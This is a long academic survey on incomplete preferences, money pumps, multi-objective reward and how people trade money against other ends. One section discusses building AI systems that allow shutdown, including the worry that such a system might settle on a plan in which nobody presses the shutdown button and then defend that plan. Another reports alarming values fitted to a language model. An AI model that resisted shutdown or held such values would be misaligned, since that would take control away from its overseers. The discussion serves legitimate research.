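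If she knew the dean's plan, she could stop partway through. Gustafsson therefore constructs a pump that works on people with foresight. The dean first asks for 20 dollars to end the meeting. If she refuses, he will offer the associate post, and if she refuses that, the assistant post. She knows she would accept the assistant post if he offered it, because it pays 1,000 more than the full professorship. She would therefore accept the associate post, since she prefers it to the assistant post. So at the start she is choosing between the associate post and the full professorship minus 20 dollars. She prefers the latter, so she pays, though she could have kept the full professorship without paying by refusing every offer.

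Preferences with gaps seem open to a similar scheme. Suppose Ruth has an accounting offer at 90,010 a year. She prefers it to accounting at 90,000, but cannot rank either against a teaching job. Philosophers take the fact that a small rise does not settle the choice as the sign that two careers are incommensurable. A recruiter offers to swap the accounting job for the teaching job, and she agrees, having no preference against it. He then offers to swap the teaching job for accounting at 90,000, and she agrees again. She has lost 10 a year, though in neither swap did she accept a job she liked less than the one she gave up.

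Gustafsson thinks this pump is too weak to show that gaps are irrational. The recruiter cannot rely on it, since Ruth may keep the teaching job. A cautious person would also refuse the first exchange, because it could leave her with a job worse than accounting at 90,010 but not with one she prefers to it. Gustafsson designs a longer scheme to exploit cautious people. In it, Ruth begins with accounting at 90,000, knows all the offers in advance, and cannot rank any of the accounting jobs against either teaching job.

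| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accounting at 89,990 | Goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | Accounting at 89,980 | Goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | Teaching at 45,000 | Goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | Teaching at 44,990 | Keeps accounting at 90,000 |

She reasons backwards from the last offer:

1. At offer 4 she might accept or refuse, because she cannot rank the two jobs.
2. At offer 3, refusing could leave her teaching for 44,990, which is worse than teaching for 45,000, and could not bring her anything she prefers to teaching for 45,000. So she would accept.
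3. At offer 2 she would therefore be choosing between accounting at 89,980 and teaching at 45,000, and might take either.
4. At offer 1, refusing could leave her with accounting at 89,980, which is worse than 89,990, and could not bring her anything she prefers to accounting at 89,990. So she accepts.

She loses 10 a year that she could have kept by refusing all four offers. Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences must be complete. He does not think it matters that nobody is likely to meet such a recruiter, because whether a person is rational should not depend on whom she meets. She also does not need to have compared every pair of jobs in advance. She only needs to be able to rank two jobs when she compares them, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the answers.

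The argument depends heavily on what Gustafsson calls *decision-tree separability*, the principle that what is rational at any point depends only on what a person can still reach from there. So at offer 4, Ruth must ignore that she has just refused the same teaching job at a slightly higher salary.

### Refusing what is worse than an earlier option

Ruth can escape both schemes if she may take her past choices into account. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a policy under which an agent that has turned an option down never chooses anything it likes less than that option. In the short scheme, Ruth gave up accounting at 90,010, so she refuses accounting at 90,000 and keeps the teaching job. In the long scheme, she can refuse the first three offers. At offer 4 the policy rules out teaching at 44,990, because she has already turned down teaching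 at 45,000, so she keeps accounting at 90,000.

If her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers, she can follow the policy without ever acting against a preference. If she couldn't, she would have passed up some option A and now face a choice between B and C, where the policy rules out B because it is worse than A, and C is worse than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Since both remaining options would be worse than A, she would have foreseen this and not passed A up.

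Thornley was responding to a claim that writers on AI safety had made for about fifteen years. They said that "coherence theorems" show that an agent may pursue a strategy that is worse by its own standards unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. He went through the theorems they cited and found that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about exploitation, and Dutch book arguments, which show that someone with incoherent degrees of belief will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose, do not restrict preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness, so if his argument for completeness fails, they are undermined too.

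In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) generalises the policy and proves that it protects an agent from sure losses, and from missing sure gains, even when the agent is uncertain what will happen. Of the acceptable plans still open to it, the agent chooses any that was not clearly worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier stage. The proofs require only that the agent's preferences contain no circles like the academic's. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley also uses a puzzle about a scuba-diving holiday and a safari to argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time.

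These policies make the right choice depend on the past. Suppose Ruth's cousin has exactly the same tastes and also holds an offer to teach at 45,000, but was never offered accounting at 90,010. The recruiter offers each of them accounting at 90,000. The cousin may accept but Ruth must refuse, although they have the same wants and options. Gustafsson thinks Ruth would be giving weight to a sunk cost, because she can no longer get accounting at 90,010 whatever she does. He considers the rule that we should keep to a plan unless we prefer to depart from it, and accepts that this rule would block his argument if rationality required us to follow it. But he sees nothing irrational in departing from a plan when we don't prefer to keep to it.

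He may be right that reason does not require Ruth to remember what she gave up, but she loses nothing by remembering it, because she does not prefer accounting at 90,000 to teaching. Most objections to honouring sunk costs concern people who make themselves worse off by doing so, such as someone who sits through a bad film because she paid for the ticket. Ruth uses the past only to settle a choice that her preferences leave open.

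The two philosophers also ask different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires of anyone, while Thornley asks what capable artificial agents will do. Programmers can build Thornley's policy into a machine whether or not rationality requires it. The policy lets an agent with incomplete preferences avoid sure losses, but the agent needs a reliable record of what it has turned down. A trader who could erase that record could exploit the agent.

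### Several utility functions at once

An agent with gaps in its preferences cannot have a utility function in the usual sense, but a set of utility functions can represent it. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that preferences over gambles have such a representation if they satisfy the usual axioms other than completeness and the prizes meet a mild technical condition. The agent likes one gamble at least as much as another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility on every function in the set.

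Two functions are enough to model Ruth's choice of jobs. On one, teaching is as good as accounting at 85,000, and on the other, it is as good as accounting at 110,000. Both functions rank teaching above accounting at 80,000 and below accounting at 120,000, so she prefers teaching in the first case and accounting in the second. At 90,000 the two rankings differ, so she has no preference. They still differ at 90,010, so the small raise does not give her one.

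In Caspar Hare's puzzle about gambling on two careers, the ten-dollar bonus raises expected utility on every one of the agent's utility functions, so an agent of this kind takes it.

A set of functions still does not always determine what to choose. Suppose the graduate with three offers accepts every possible weighting of pay and interest. The museum beats the bank when pay has a weight of 0.3 and beats the dig when pay has a weight of 0.7, so no other job beats it on every weighting, and undominated choice allows it. But no single weighting puts the museum first. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe a procedure by the philosopher Isaac Levi that would exclude the museum, because it admits only options that come out best on at least one mixture of an agent's values. Petersen's and Thornley's policies compare options in pairs and would not exclude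 the museum if the graduate cannot randomise.

The AI researcher John Wentworth suggested treating each of an agent's utility functions as a *subagent*, like a member of a committee that accepts a trade only if nobody objects. Such a committee might refuse to trade mushroom pizza for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom, so it keeps whichever it has. Nobody can drain its money through a series of trades, because every trade it accepts leaves no member worse off. Wentworth thought financial markets worked similarly, since a market of traders can be hard to exploit without having a utility function of its own.

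Wentworth changed his mind after an argument from Nate Soares, another AI researcher. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) explain why, using the example of two people, David and John, who share a pizza and value the toppings like this.

| | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John objects if someone offers to exchange mushroom for anchovy, and David objects if someone offers to exchange anchovy for pepperoni. They could both gain by agreeing in advance to allow both trades.

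For example, suppose they start with mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half. They then get one offer, anchovy if they have mushroom or pepperoni if they have anchovy. With vetoes, they keep what they have, and their average utilities are 2 for David and 1.5 for John. If they give up their vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, and the averages rise to 2.5 and 2. They now act as if they ranked sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, which is the order they would get by adding their utilities.

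The agreement needs adjusting if one offer is rarer than the other. Suppose that when they have mushroom, the offer of anchovy comes only half the time. If both always gave up their vetoes, David would still average 2 and gain nothing. They can fix this by tossing a coin at the start to decide whether David gives up his veto. David then averages 2.25 and John 1.75, so both gain. Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make such agreements with themselves until a single utility function describes them.

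This argument has gaps, some of which they point out. It assumes that David and John expect the same offers, and that they plan ahead when they sign the agreement but not when they trade. It is also about a committee that judges each trade separately. An agent following Petersen's rule judges whole plans, so it could accept anchovy to reach pepperoni without first ranking anchovy against mushroom.

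### Whether the gaps survive

Petersen uses the term *trammelling concern* for the worry that such an agent will end up acting as if its preferences were complete. Once Ruth has given up an accounting job that pays 90,010, she will refuse every accounting job that pays less. An observer who met her that day might think she prefers teaching to all of those jobs.

Petersen answers that a settled plan is different from a preference. A mule that cannot rank hay and water may pick arbitrarily and walk towards the hay. Anyone watching can predict where it will stop, but the mule was free to choose the water when it set out. Wentworth objects, in a comment on the article, that this only moves the problem to the start, because once the agent has chosen a plan, it acts as if it had complete preferences that favour the plan.

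Wentworth's objection has some mathematical support. If an agent has a finite number of utility functions and can randomise among plans, every undominated plan maximises some weighted sum of those functions. David and John's agreement, for instance, maximises the plain sum of their utilities. So once an agent has chosen an undominated plan, it will act like an agent with a single set of weights. But its preferences don't determine those weights, and it could have chosen a plan that fits different ones.

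The disagreement matters for Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that let people shut them down. A system that prefers to keep running has a reason to resist shutdown, and one that prefers to stop has a reason to get itself shut down. Designers could try to make the system exactly indifferent, but a slight change to either option would then give it a preference. If its preferences were incomplete, it would still have no preference between the two after small changes. Wentworth worries that such a system might settle at the start on a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button and then defend that plan.

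Petersen also proves a limit on how far an agent's choices can become fixed when it discovers choices it had not planned for. If the agent's options fall into separate classes, so that it can rank any two options in the same class but none from different classes, the best option in each class always stays open to it. This guarantee may cover the mule, if no amount of hay is comparable with any amount of water. It does not cover Ruth, because she can rank accounting at 120,000 against both accounting at 90,000 and teaching, but cannot rank those two against each other. Nor does it cover many of the best-known examples of incommensurable careers, which are like Ruth's.

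### Whether one reward is enough

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to increase a number called the reward. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward Is Enough* (2021) that maximising reward could produce abilities as varied as perception, language and social intelligence. They did not consider several goals an obstacle, because one number can represent a weighted combination of them.

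Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that designers who combine objectives into one number have to settle the trade-off before they know what the agent can achieve. If people's priorities later change, the agent may have to learn again, whereas an agent that keeps a separate reward for each objective can reuse what it has learned. They also thought a powerful agent with a single reward would be more dangerous, since that reward might leave out something that matters.

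An agent with a single reward can become very capable even if its designers chose the wrong trade-off between objectives, so neither side's strongest point refutes the other. If the trade-off is known and complete, the designers can always express it by giving each whole course of events one number, but they may not be able to split that number into rewards for single steps. David Abel and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that rewards for single steps cannot express certain simple tasks.

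Suppose a robot passes two junctions, and its owner wants it to turn the same way at both but does not mind which way. Its total reward is the reward for its first turn plus the reward for its second. If left-left and right-right both earn the highest possible total, the totals for left-right and right-left must also add up to twice that amount. Neither can exceed the maximum, so both equal it, and the robot has no reason to avoid them. The designers can fix this by letting the second reward depend on the first turn, but then the robot needs some record of the past, as Ruth's policy of refusing worse jobs does.

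### Machines that do not find choices hard

More recently, Wang has argued that artificial agents built to optimise cannot recognise hard choices. A weighted sum gives every pair of options a winner or a tie. Undominated choice can permit both options when one is plainly preferable, when they are equally good, and when they are incommensurable, and it does not distinguish these cases. A system that learns from people's choices has a similar difficulty. Someone who books a trip to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after long thought, and the booking looks the same in all three cases.

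Wang suggests giving the agent several reward functions with slightly different weights and letting it form a preference only when all the functions agree. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for cost and 5 for architecture, Barcelona scores 5 for cost and 8 for architecture, and the agent uses two functions.

| Weight on cost | Lisbon | Barcelona | Lisbon with a cost score of 8.5 | Lisbon with a cost score of 10 |
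|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 8.0 |

The functions disagree about the original choice, so the agent treats it as hard. The disagreement remains if Lisbon becomes slightly cheaper, as one would expect if the cities are incommensurable, but ends if Lisbon becomes much cheaper. This method is very close to applying Dubra and colleagues' set of utility functions to a machine. Its weakness is that designers still have to decide which weights to allow. The agent would treat few choices as hard if they allowed only weights between 0.49 and 0.51, and nearly all choices as hard if they allowed every weight from 0 to 1.

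Wang accepts that the proposal will not always be useful. A car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous, and someone who cannot decide between Lisbon and Barcelona may be happy for the machine to pick either. The proposal suits slower and more important decisions, such as a policy for allocating livers. Even there, Wang thinks, recognising a hard choice is easier for a machine than resolving it. People sometimes resolve hard choices by deliberating until they care about something more than they did before, and a machine that did this would change the objectives its designers had given it.

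London and Mohseni give a more optimistic account of deliberation. In their example, an arborist and a baker want the same rare orange, and at first they see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. After thinking about what they want it for, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Each can have everything they want, so they no longer need to decide how much of the orange each deserves.

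The same can happen within one person. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility, because considering an option in more detail reveals different versions of it and lets a person choose the better one. Suppose Ruth values teaching at 50 and accounting at 52. She has not thought about whether she would rather teach infants or teenagers, but she expects that on reflection one would be worth 60 to her and the other 40, which average to 50. If she chooses now, she will choose accounting. If she thinks first, she can expect to find the version of teaching worth 60, which is 8 more than accounting.

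The theorem applies only if she does not expect reflection to make teaching as a whole look better or worse than it does now. She also has to weigh the gain against the time she spends thinking. London and Mohseni extend the result to Levi's agents, who have no single exchange rate between their values. Such an agent can choose without an exchange rate if refinement reveals a version of one option that is better than the other in every respect the agent cares about. But the theorem does not guarantee that such a version exists. The result also concerns people who specify commitments they already have, so the reluctant father cannot use it to decide whether to trust the values he would acquire by having a child.

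### What forced choices conceal

Developers often learn what people want from an AI system by showing them two outputs and asking which is better. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person as having several priorities, each with its own complete ranking of the rules a system might follow. In one example, a runaway trolley can spare either a thousand people or the person's mother. A priority for saving more lives and a priority for protecting family give opposite answers, and the person may have no settled view of which should prevail. If the trolley can spare either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, no priority gives any answer. A form with only two boxes records a choice in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the person's priorities conflicted or gave no answer.

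Some priorities also concern the system's decisions as a whole. For example, someone may want it to avoid placing most of the harm on one group, which depends on its decisions across many cases. Flanigan and Si show that pairwise questions about single cases can fail to reveal such a priority at all, even if the researchers know that people may have one.

Flanigan and Si simulated people who are undecided but have to answer anyway, for example by choosing at random or by always following one priority. The system learned their priorities less accurately, with large losses on some measures and modest ones on others. When people could report that they were undecided, the system needed considerably fewer questions, because the report showed that their priorities were in conflict or that none of them applied.

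The same difficulty affects research on the preferences of language models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models to choose between two described outcomes and tried to fit a utility function to the answers. Larger models gave more consistent answers, with fewer circular preferences, and a single function fitted them better. Some of the implied values were alarming. According to the fitted function, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

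Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell challenged this interpretation the same year in *Randomness, Not Representation*. When they allowed the model to give a neutral answer, it mostly did so instead of favouring one country's citizens. The exchange rate may therefore describe how the model responds when it has to pick a side. Wang's broader criticism is that studies treating language models as economic agents assume from the start that a model either has a preference or is indifferent.

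The good fit is still some evidence against large gaps. If a model were equally likely to choose either of two outcomes, and remained so after a clear improvement to one of them, a single utility function would fit its answers badly. But if the model always settled such cases by the same rule, such as picking whatever saves more lives, its answers could fit well despite the gap. A better test would be to let the model decline to choose, then improve one outcome slightly and check whether it still declines. A model that was merely indifferent should now choose the improved outcome.

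*Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* suggests that people and language models sometimes imitate expected-utility maximisers (or VNM agents, after von Neumann and Morgenstern) because they have learned to regard them as ideal. So even if language models are becoming more like maximisers, the reason may not be that every capable mind has to become one. Other patterns of thought might reinforce themselves in the same way. The essay's main candidate is an economy, which becomes better at achieving things over time without having a fixed utility function. Someone who worries about a flood may spend money preparing for it, and will then have less influence over what the economy produces if the flood never comes. Adding a chance of a flood can therefore change what the economy will do when there is no flood, which violates the independence axiom.

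A commenter on the essay objects that agents who care only about the distant future will have more effect on it than agents who also care about other things, such as keeping humans in control. The reply is that such an agent might do better by creating agents unlike itself. For example, a mind that wanted only to map one branch of mathematics might get further by creating researchers who love mathematics in general, because discoveries in one branch often help another and the mind could not supervise all the researchers' work. This is possible, but nobody has shown how an economy or any other kind of mind would keep its character as it grew more powerful. The essay points out that nobody has shown this for a utility maximiser either.

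## How people trade money against other ends

Mill told economists to keep comparing their predictions of how a wealth-seeker would behave with what people do. For most of the next 150 years, economists could check these predictions only against prices and wages, which reflect many motives at once. Since the 1980s, experimenters have also paid people to play simple games in which someone who wants only money has one best move.

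### Dividing money with a stranger

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who wanted only money would accept any positive offer, so a proposer who expected this and also wanted only money would offer the smallest coin. University students, however, most often offer half, and they reject offers of 20 per cent about half the time.

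Students might be unusual, so Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*, tried the game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Each of the 564 pairs played once, anonymously, for a stake of at least a day's wages. These are five of the groups.

| Society | Pairs | Mean offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aché (Paraguay) | 51 | 48% | 0 |
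| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 30 | 43% | 8 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 70 | 37% | 0 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 55 | 33% | 13 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 21 | 26% | 1 |

Proposers did not commonly offer the minimum in any of the fifteen societies. Responders came closer to the model, and in about half the societies they behaved roughly as if they wanted only money. The Machiguenga, for example, accepted nearly everything, although more than three-quarters of their offers were below 30 per cent. The Au and their neighbours the Gnau, in whose societies accepting a large gift creates a large debt, rejected offers above half about as readily as low ones.

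A high offer need not come from generosity, because a proposer who wants only money should still offer enough to avoid rejection. Henrich and colleagues therefore estimated which offer would have earned the most in each group, given what responders there refused. Where they could make this estimate, the mean offer was always higher, and in about half of these groups the difference was too large to put down to chance. Dislike of risk doesn't explain the gap. Even in the mildest case that needed explaining, a proposer would have had to value a 50% chance of nine dollars at four cents. Pessimism about rejection might explain it, even for proposers who wanted only money. In several groups, people offered just over the highest amount that a responder might plausibly refuse.

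The *dictator game* rules out this explanation, because the second player cannot refuse the offer. The Orma of Kenya gave away 31 per cent on average, the Tsimane 32 and the Hadza 20, and few or none kept everything. These gifts are the study's best evidence against the claim that people act from a single motive, although a player might still have wanted to impress the experimenter.

Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where their work depended more on cooperation. The team found the link with markets again in a second round of experiments, published in 2010. So people with more practice at dealing with strangers for money behaved less like economic man in this game. This does not make the Machiguenga selfish, because people who make and accept low offers may be favouring their families and local networks over strangers, as an essay on Evonomics suggests.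 The essay adds that chimpanzees, which do not reject low offers, are the closest match to economic man so far.

### Fairness inside a utility function

Economists soon found a way to describe the responders as maximisers. In a model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, the utility of a player who ends up with less than the other is her money minus a multiple, α, of the gap between them. If she accepts 2 out of 10, her utility is 2 − 6α. If she rejects, both players get nothing and her utility is 0. She therefore rejects the offer if α is more than a third. She has a complete ranking and a definite rate at which she exchanges money for equality, even though money isn't her only motive.

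The model wrongly implies that the size of the sum makes no difference, because 2,000 out of 10,000 gives her 2,000 − 6,000α, which is negative for the same values of α. Henrich and colleagues cite several experiments in which raising the stakes, in some cases to three months' income, changed little. But low offers are rare when the stakes are high, so these experiments gave few chances to observe a rejection. Steffen Andersen and colleagues used instructions that encouraged low offers in villages in north-east India, and reported in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011) that rejections almost disappeared when the sum was worth many months of work. Most of these villagers seem to have been willing to give up a small amount of money to punish an insulting offer, but not a large amount.

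The model also implies that a responder considers only the final sums. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested this in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003) by limiting the proposer to two possible offers. An offer of 2 out of 10 was rejected by 44 per cent of responders when the proposer could have split the money equally, but by 9 per cent when his only alternative was to keep all 10. No utility function that depends only on the two players' money can produce both results.

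A defender of utility theory can add the proposer's alternatives to the list of things responders care about, and responders probably do care about them. But each such addition makes the theory harder to refute, which is why critics call it empty. The defence has content only if economists settle the list before they see the next results.

### Pay given up for better work

According to the theory of net advantages, pleasant jobs should pay less than unpleasant ones that need the same skills. Wage records often don't show this, partly because able people get both better pay and better conditions. Suppose a brilliant biologist is offered 100,000 by a firm that keeps its research secret and 85,000 by a firm that lets her publish, while an average biologist is offered only 70,000 by the secretive firm. The secretive firm's offers average 85,000, the same as the offer that allows publishing, so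 publishing seems to cost nothing, even though the brilliant biologist would give up 15,000 to do it.

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern compared the several job offers that individual postdoctoral biologists received. The jobs that gave them more freedom to do science paid less, even when he left out offers from universities. The pattern appeared only when he compared offers made to the same person. In *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach found that young scientists vary widely in how much pay they would give up for such freedom.

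Many of the scientists in Stern's study seem to have made the same kind of choice as Ruth. But a defender of the one-motive claim can reply that they may have accepted lower pay to earn more later, because publications build a reputation. The reply would fail if scientists close to retirement accepted the same cut in pay, since they would have little time to earn it back.

Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, advertised real jobs at a national call centre and asked each applicant to choose between ordinary office hours and a different arrangement. They randomly varied the difference in pay between the two options to estimate how many people would accept each trade. According to J-PAL, a research network, about 7,000 job-seekers took part. The average applicant would give up 20 per cent of wages to avoid a schedule that the employer sets at short notice, and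 8 per cent to work from home. Most would give up no pay to choose their own hours.

Valuations vary widely around the average. NBER's *Putting Price Tags on Alternative Work Arrangements* (2016) reports that nearly 40 per cent of applicants would refuse a schedule set by the employer even for 25 per cent more pay. Mas and Pallais found similar results in a nationally representative survey, but the valuations may depend heavily on occupation and date. Zoë Cullen, Bobak Pakzad-Hurson and Ricardo Perez-Truglia estimated in *Home Sweet Home* (2025) that American technology workers would give up about 25 per cent of their pay for a job that was at least partly remote.

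These results are hard to reconcile with the view that workers want only money. They are less of a problem for Mill, whose wealth-seeker also dislikes labour and enjoys leisure. A draft of the call-centre study, also called *Valuing alternative work arrangements*, attributes most of the 20 per cent to a dislike of working in the evening and at weekends. Stern's biologists are harder for Mill to accommodate, because they accepted less money for the same amount of work to do the kind they preferred. Neither study shows that pay and good work share a common measure. Like Wicksteed's guinea, these percentages are rates of exchange for a particular person choosing between particular jobs.

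A survey by Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues (2012) comes closer to testing whether people pursue a single ultimate good. One question described a job paying 80,000 dollars that allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and another paying 140,000 that allows six. The researchers asked people which job they would choose and which would make them happier. The two answers usually matched. When they differed, people often chose the better-paid job even though they expected to be happier in the other. Across the survey's questions, a sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and their family's happiness helped explain people's choices. So people do not seem to aim only at their own happiness, at least when they answer hypothetical questions. A hedonist about value can accept this and say that those who chose the money made a mistake.

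### Payments that reduce cooperation

If people want money among other things, paying them to do something should make them more willing to do it. In 1993, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found an apparent exception in Switzerland, where the authorities were looking for somewhere to store nuclear waste. They asked residents of possible sites whether they would accept the store, and then whether they would accept it if parliament paid every resident. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that acceptance fell from 50.8 to 24.6 per cent in a survey of 305 residents and from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent in another of 206. The size of the payment, up to 8,700 dollars a person, made no difference. When the researchers raised the offer for those who had refused it, only one person changed their mind.

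Economists call this *crowding out*, because the payment seems to displace a motive such as civic duty. The fall in acceptance is hard to reconcile with the claim that people have a single motive. Someone who sought only wealth might refuse the waste at any price on offer, but he would not accept it for nothing and then refuse it when offered 8,700 dollars, unless he learned something new from the offer, for instance that the store was more dangerous than he had thought.

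Later studies of unwelcome construction projects have produced conflicting results. *Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?* (2017), a large randomised experiment in Germany, found that payments to individuals lowered support for new lines and payments to the community had no effect. In another randomised experiment, *Nuclear Waste in My Backyard* (2024), Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues concluded that payments combined with a local referendum could solve the problem of where to put the waste. Perhaps residents are less likely to regard money as a bribe if they can vote on the whole arrangement. All these studies relied on what people said they would accept, and no respondent had to live near a project as a result.

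The most famous example of crowding out concerns real behaviour. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted how many parents collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa over twenty weeks. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began to fine parents 10 shekels (less than three dollars at the time) for being more than ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later, these centres dropped the fine. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre per week.

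| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations for this. Many people accept the first, that the fine turned a moral obligation into a purchase. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher late could now buy her time for less than the price of a babysitter. The second explanation assumes that every parent is perfectly selfish. At first the parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might have expelled the child. The fine suggested that the worst penalty was 10 shekels. Parents would not forget this when the fine ended, so the second explanation easily accounts for the last column. The first needs the extra assumption that once people have treated something as a commodity, they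 go on doing so. Gneezy and Rustichini thought they could not decide between the two from their data, so the study is weaker evidence against economic man than its reputation suggests.

They also described an experiment that a selfish parent's reasoning explains less well. Students who had already earned 60 shekels for turning up answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. Those promised a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those told nothing about further payment, but larger rewards did not have this effect. In a field experiment reported in *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024), students collecting money for charity also collected less with a low reward than with no reward. The day-care result has been harder to reproduce. When researchers described a similar centre to people online, a fine made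 them less willing to be late, and they returned to their earlier answers when the fine ended. But people may not be good at predicting how a fine would affect them.

### When payments work as economists expect

During the Covid-19 pandemic, some governments paid people to get vaccinated, which let researchers test for crowding out on a large scale. In *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023) followed 5,019 Swedes, 1,131 of whom had randomly been offered 200 kronor (about 24 dollars) for a first dose. The offer had raised uptake of that dose by 4 percentage points. Public records showed that people offered the money were no less likely to take an unpaid second dose, and in surveys they felt no less of a moral duty to do so. For every outcome, the researchers could rule out harm as large as a fifth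 of a standard deviation, usually considered a small effect. Their second study, with 3,062 Americans, also found no harm.

Huynh, Jacinto and Huynh (2025), in *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation*, came to the opposite conclusion after surveying 513 unvaccinated adults in Los Angeles who were unwilling or unsure about getting the vaccine. One group said whether they would consider a free vaccine. The other group first considered payments of 500, 100 and 50 dollars, then said whether they would take it for free. Huynh and colleagues estimate that mentioning money put off 14 per cent of participants. It also made people more likely to doubt that the vaccine was safe.

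The Swedish evidence is stronger because it includes real vaccinations, while the Los Angeles study recorded only intentions. The order of the questions also matters, because someone who has just considered 500 dollars may refuse an unpaid vaccination as a poor offer, even if their sense of duty hasn't weakened. Still, both results can be true, since Sweden's figures are averages over a broad population and could hide a small group of suspicious people who react badly to payment.

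Conservation programmes also give reason to doubt that crowding out is common. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) combined experiments in which 2,894 farmers, fishers and other resource users made 44,540 decisions. On average, payments increased conservation, and after they stopped, people conserved no less than before they began. Crowding out is more evident in laboratory games between employers and workers. In the eight experiments of *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024), contracts with explicit incentives could reduce voluntary cooperation even after the contracts ended. In a donation game, Lancker et al. (2025) found that private rewards discouraged the most generous donors most, as one would expect if these donors began with the strongest motives other than reward.

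Crowding out is therefore real in some settings, but nobody can yet predict reliably where it will occur. It is also weaker evidence against utility theory than against the idea that people seek only wealth. Bruers (2024), in *Review of behavioral economics models of the altruistic crowding‐out effect*, describes 13 models in which people who respond to a payment by helping less are maximising expected utility. Suppose a woman gets 10 units of satisfaction from giving blood as a gift and loses 8 to the trouble of doing it. The total is 2, so she gives blood. If a payment of 20 dollars adds 2 units but reduces her satisfaction by 6, because the act no longer feels like a gift, the total falls to −2 and she stops giving. A payment of 60 dollars adds 6 units instead of 2, which brings the total back to 2, and she gives blood again.

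An economist can probably fit one of the 13 models to any result, but each model can be refuted. If this woman's satisfaction falls by a fixed 6 units, a large enough payment must bring her back. If payments work by conveying bad news, they should not have that effect on someone who already knows the facts. If people refuse money because they want to look generous, they should accept it when nobody can find out.

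### Trades that people refuse to consider

The Swiss residents refused an offered price, but people also object when others merely think about a price. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, observe that people asked what their children or friendships are worth in money find the question offensive as well as difficult. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied this reaction experimentally in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. They define a sacred value as one that a community treats as having infinite significance that "precludes comparisons, trade-offs" and any other mixing with ordinary values (quoted in Bet On It's *Tetlock the Prophet*).

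In one scenario, a hospital administrator has to decide whether to spend a million dollars on a transplant for a dying five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Participants disapproved of an administrator who chose the other needs. They also thought worse of one who saved the boy after long thought than of one who saved him at once. When the choice was between two dying children, they thought better of an administrator who took his time. After reading about people who put a price on sacred values, participants were also more willing to support a good cause, which is one form of what Tetlock and colleagues call moral cleansing.

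This looks like evidence for Raz's view that a true friend would resent an offer of money for the friendship. It also suggests that many people do not accept the one-measure claim about lives and money. But they could easily rank the options, since they had no doubt that the administrator should save the boy. They resented any sign that he had found the decision close.

People's refusals to trade sacred values for money seem less absolute than they sound. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept such a trade if someone presents it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. For instance, an administrator might say that the money will save other patients. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000) that people who called a value absolute would often give some of it up when the loss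 was small or unlikely enough.

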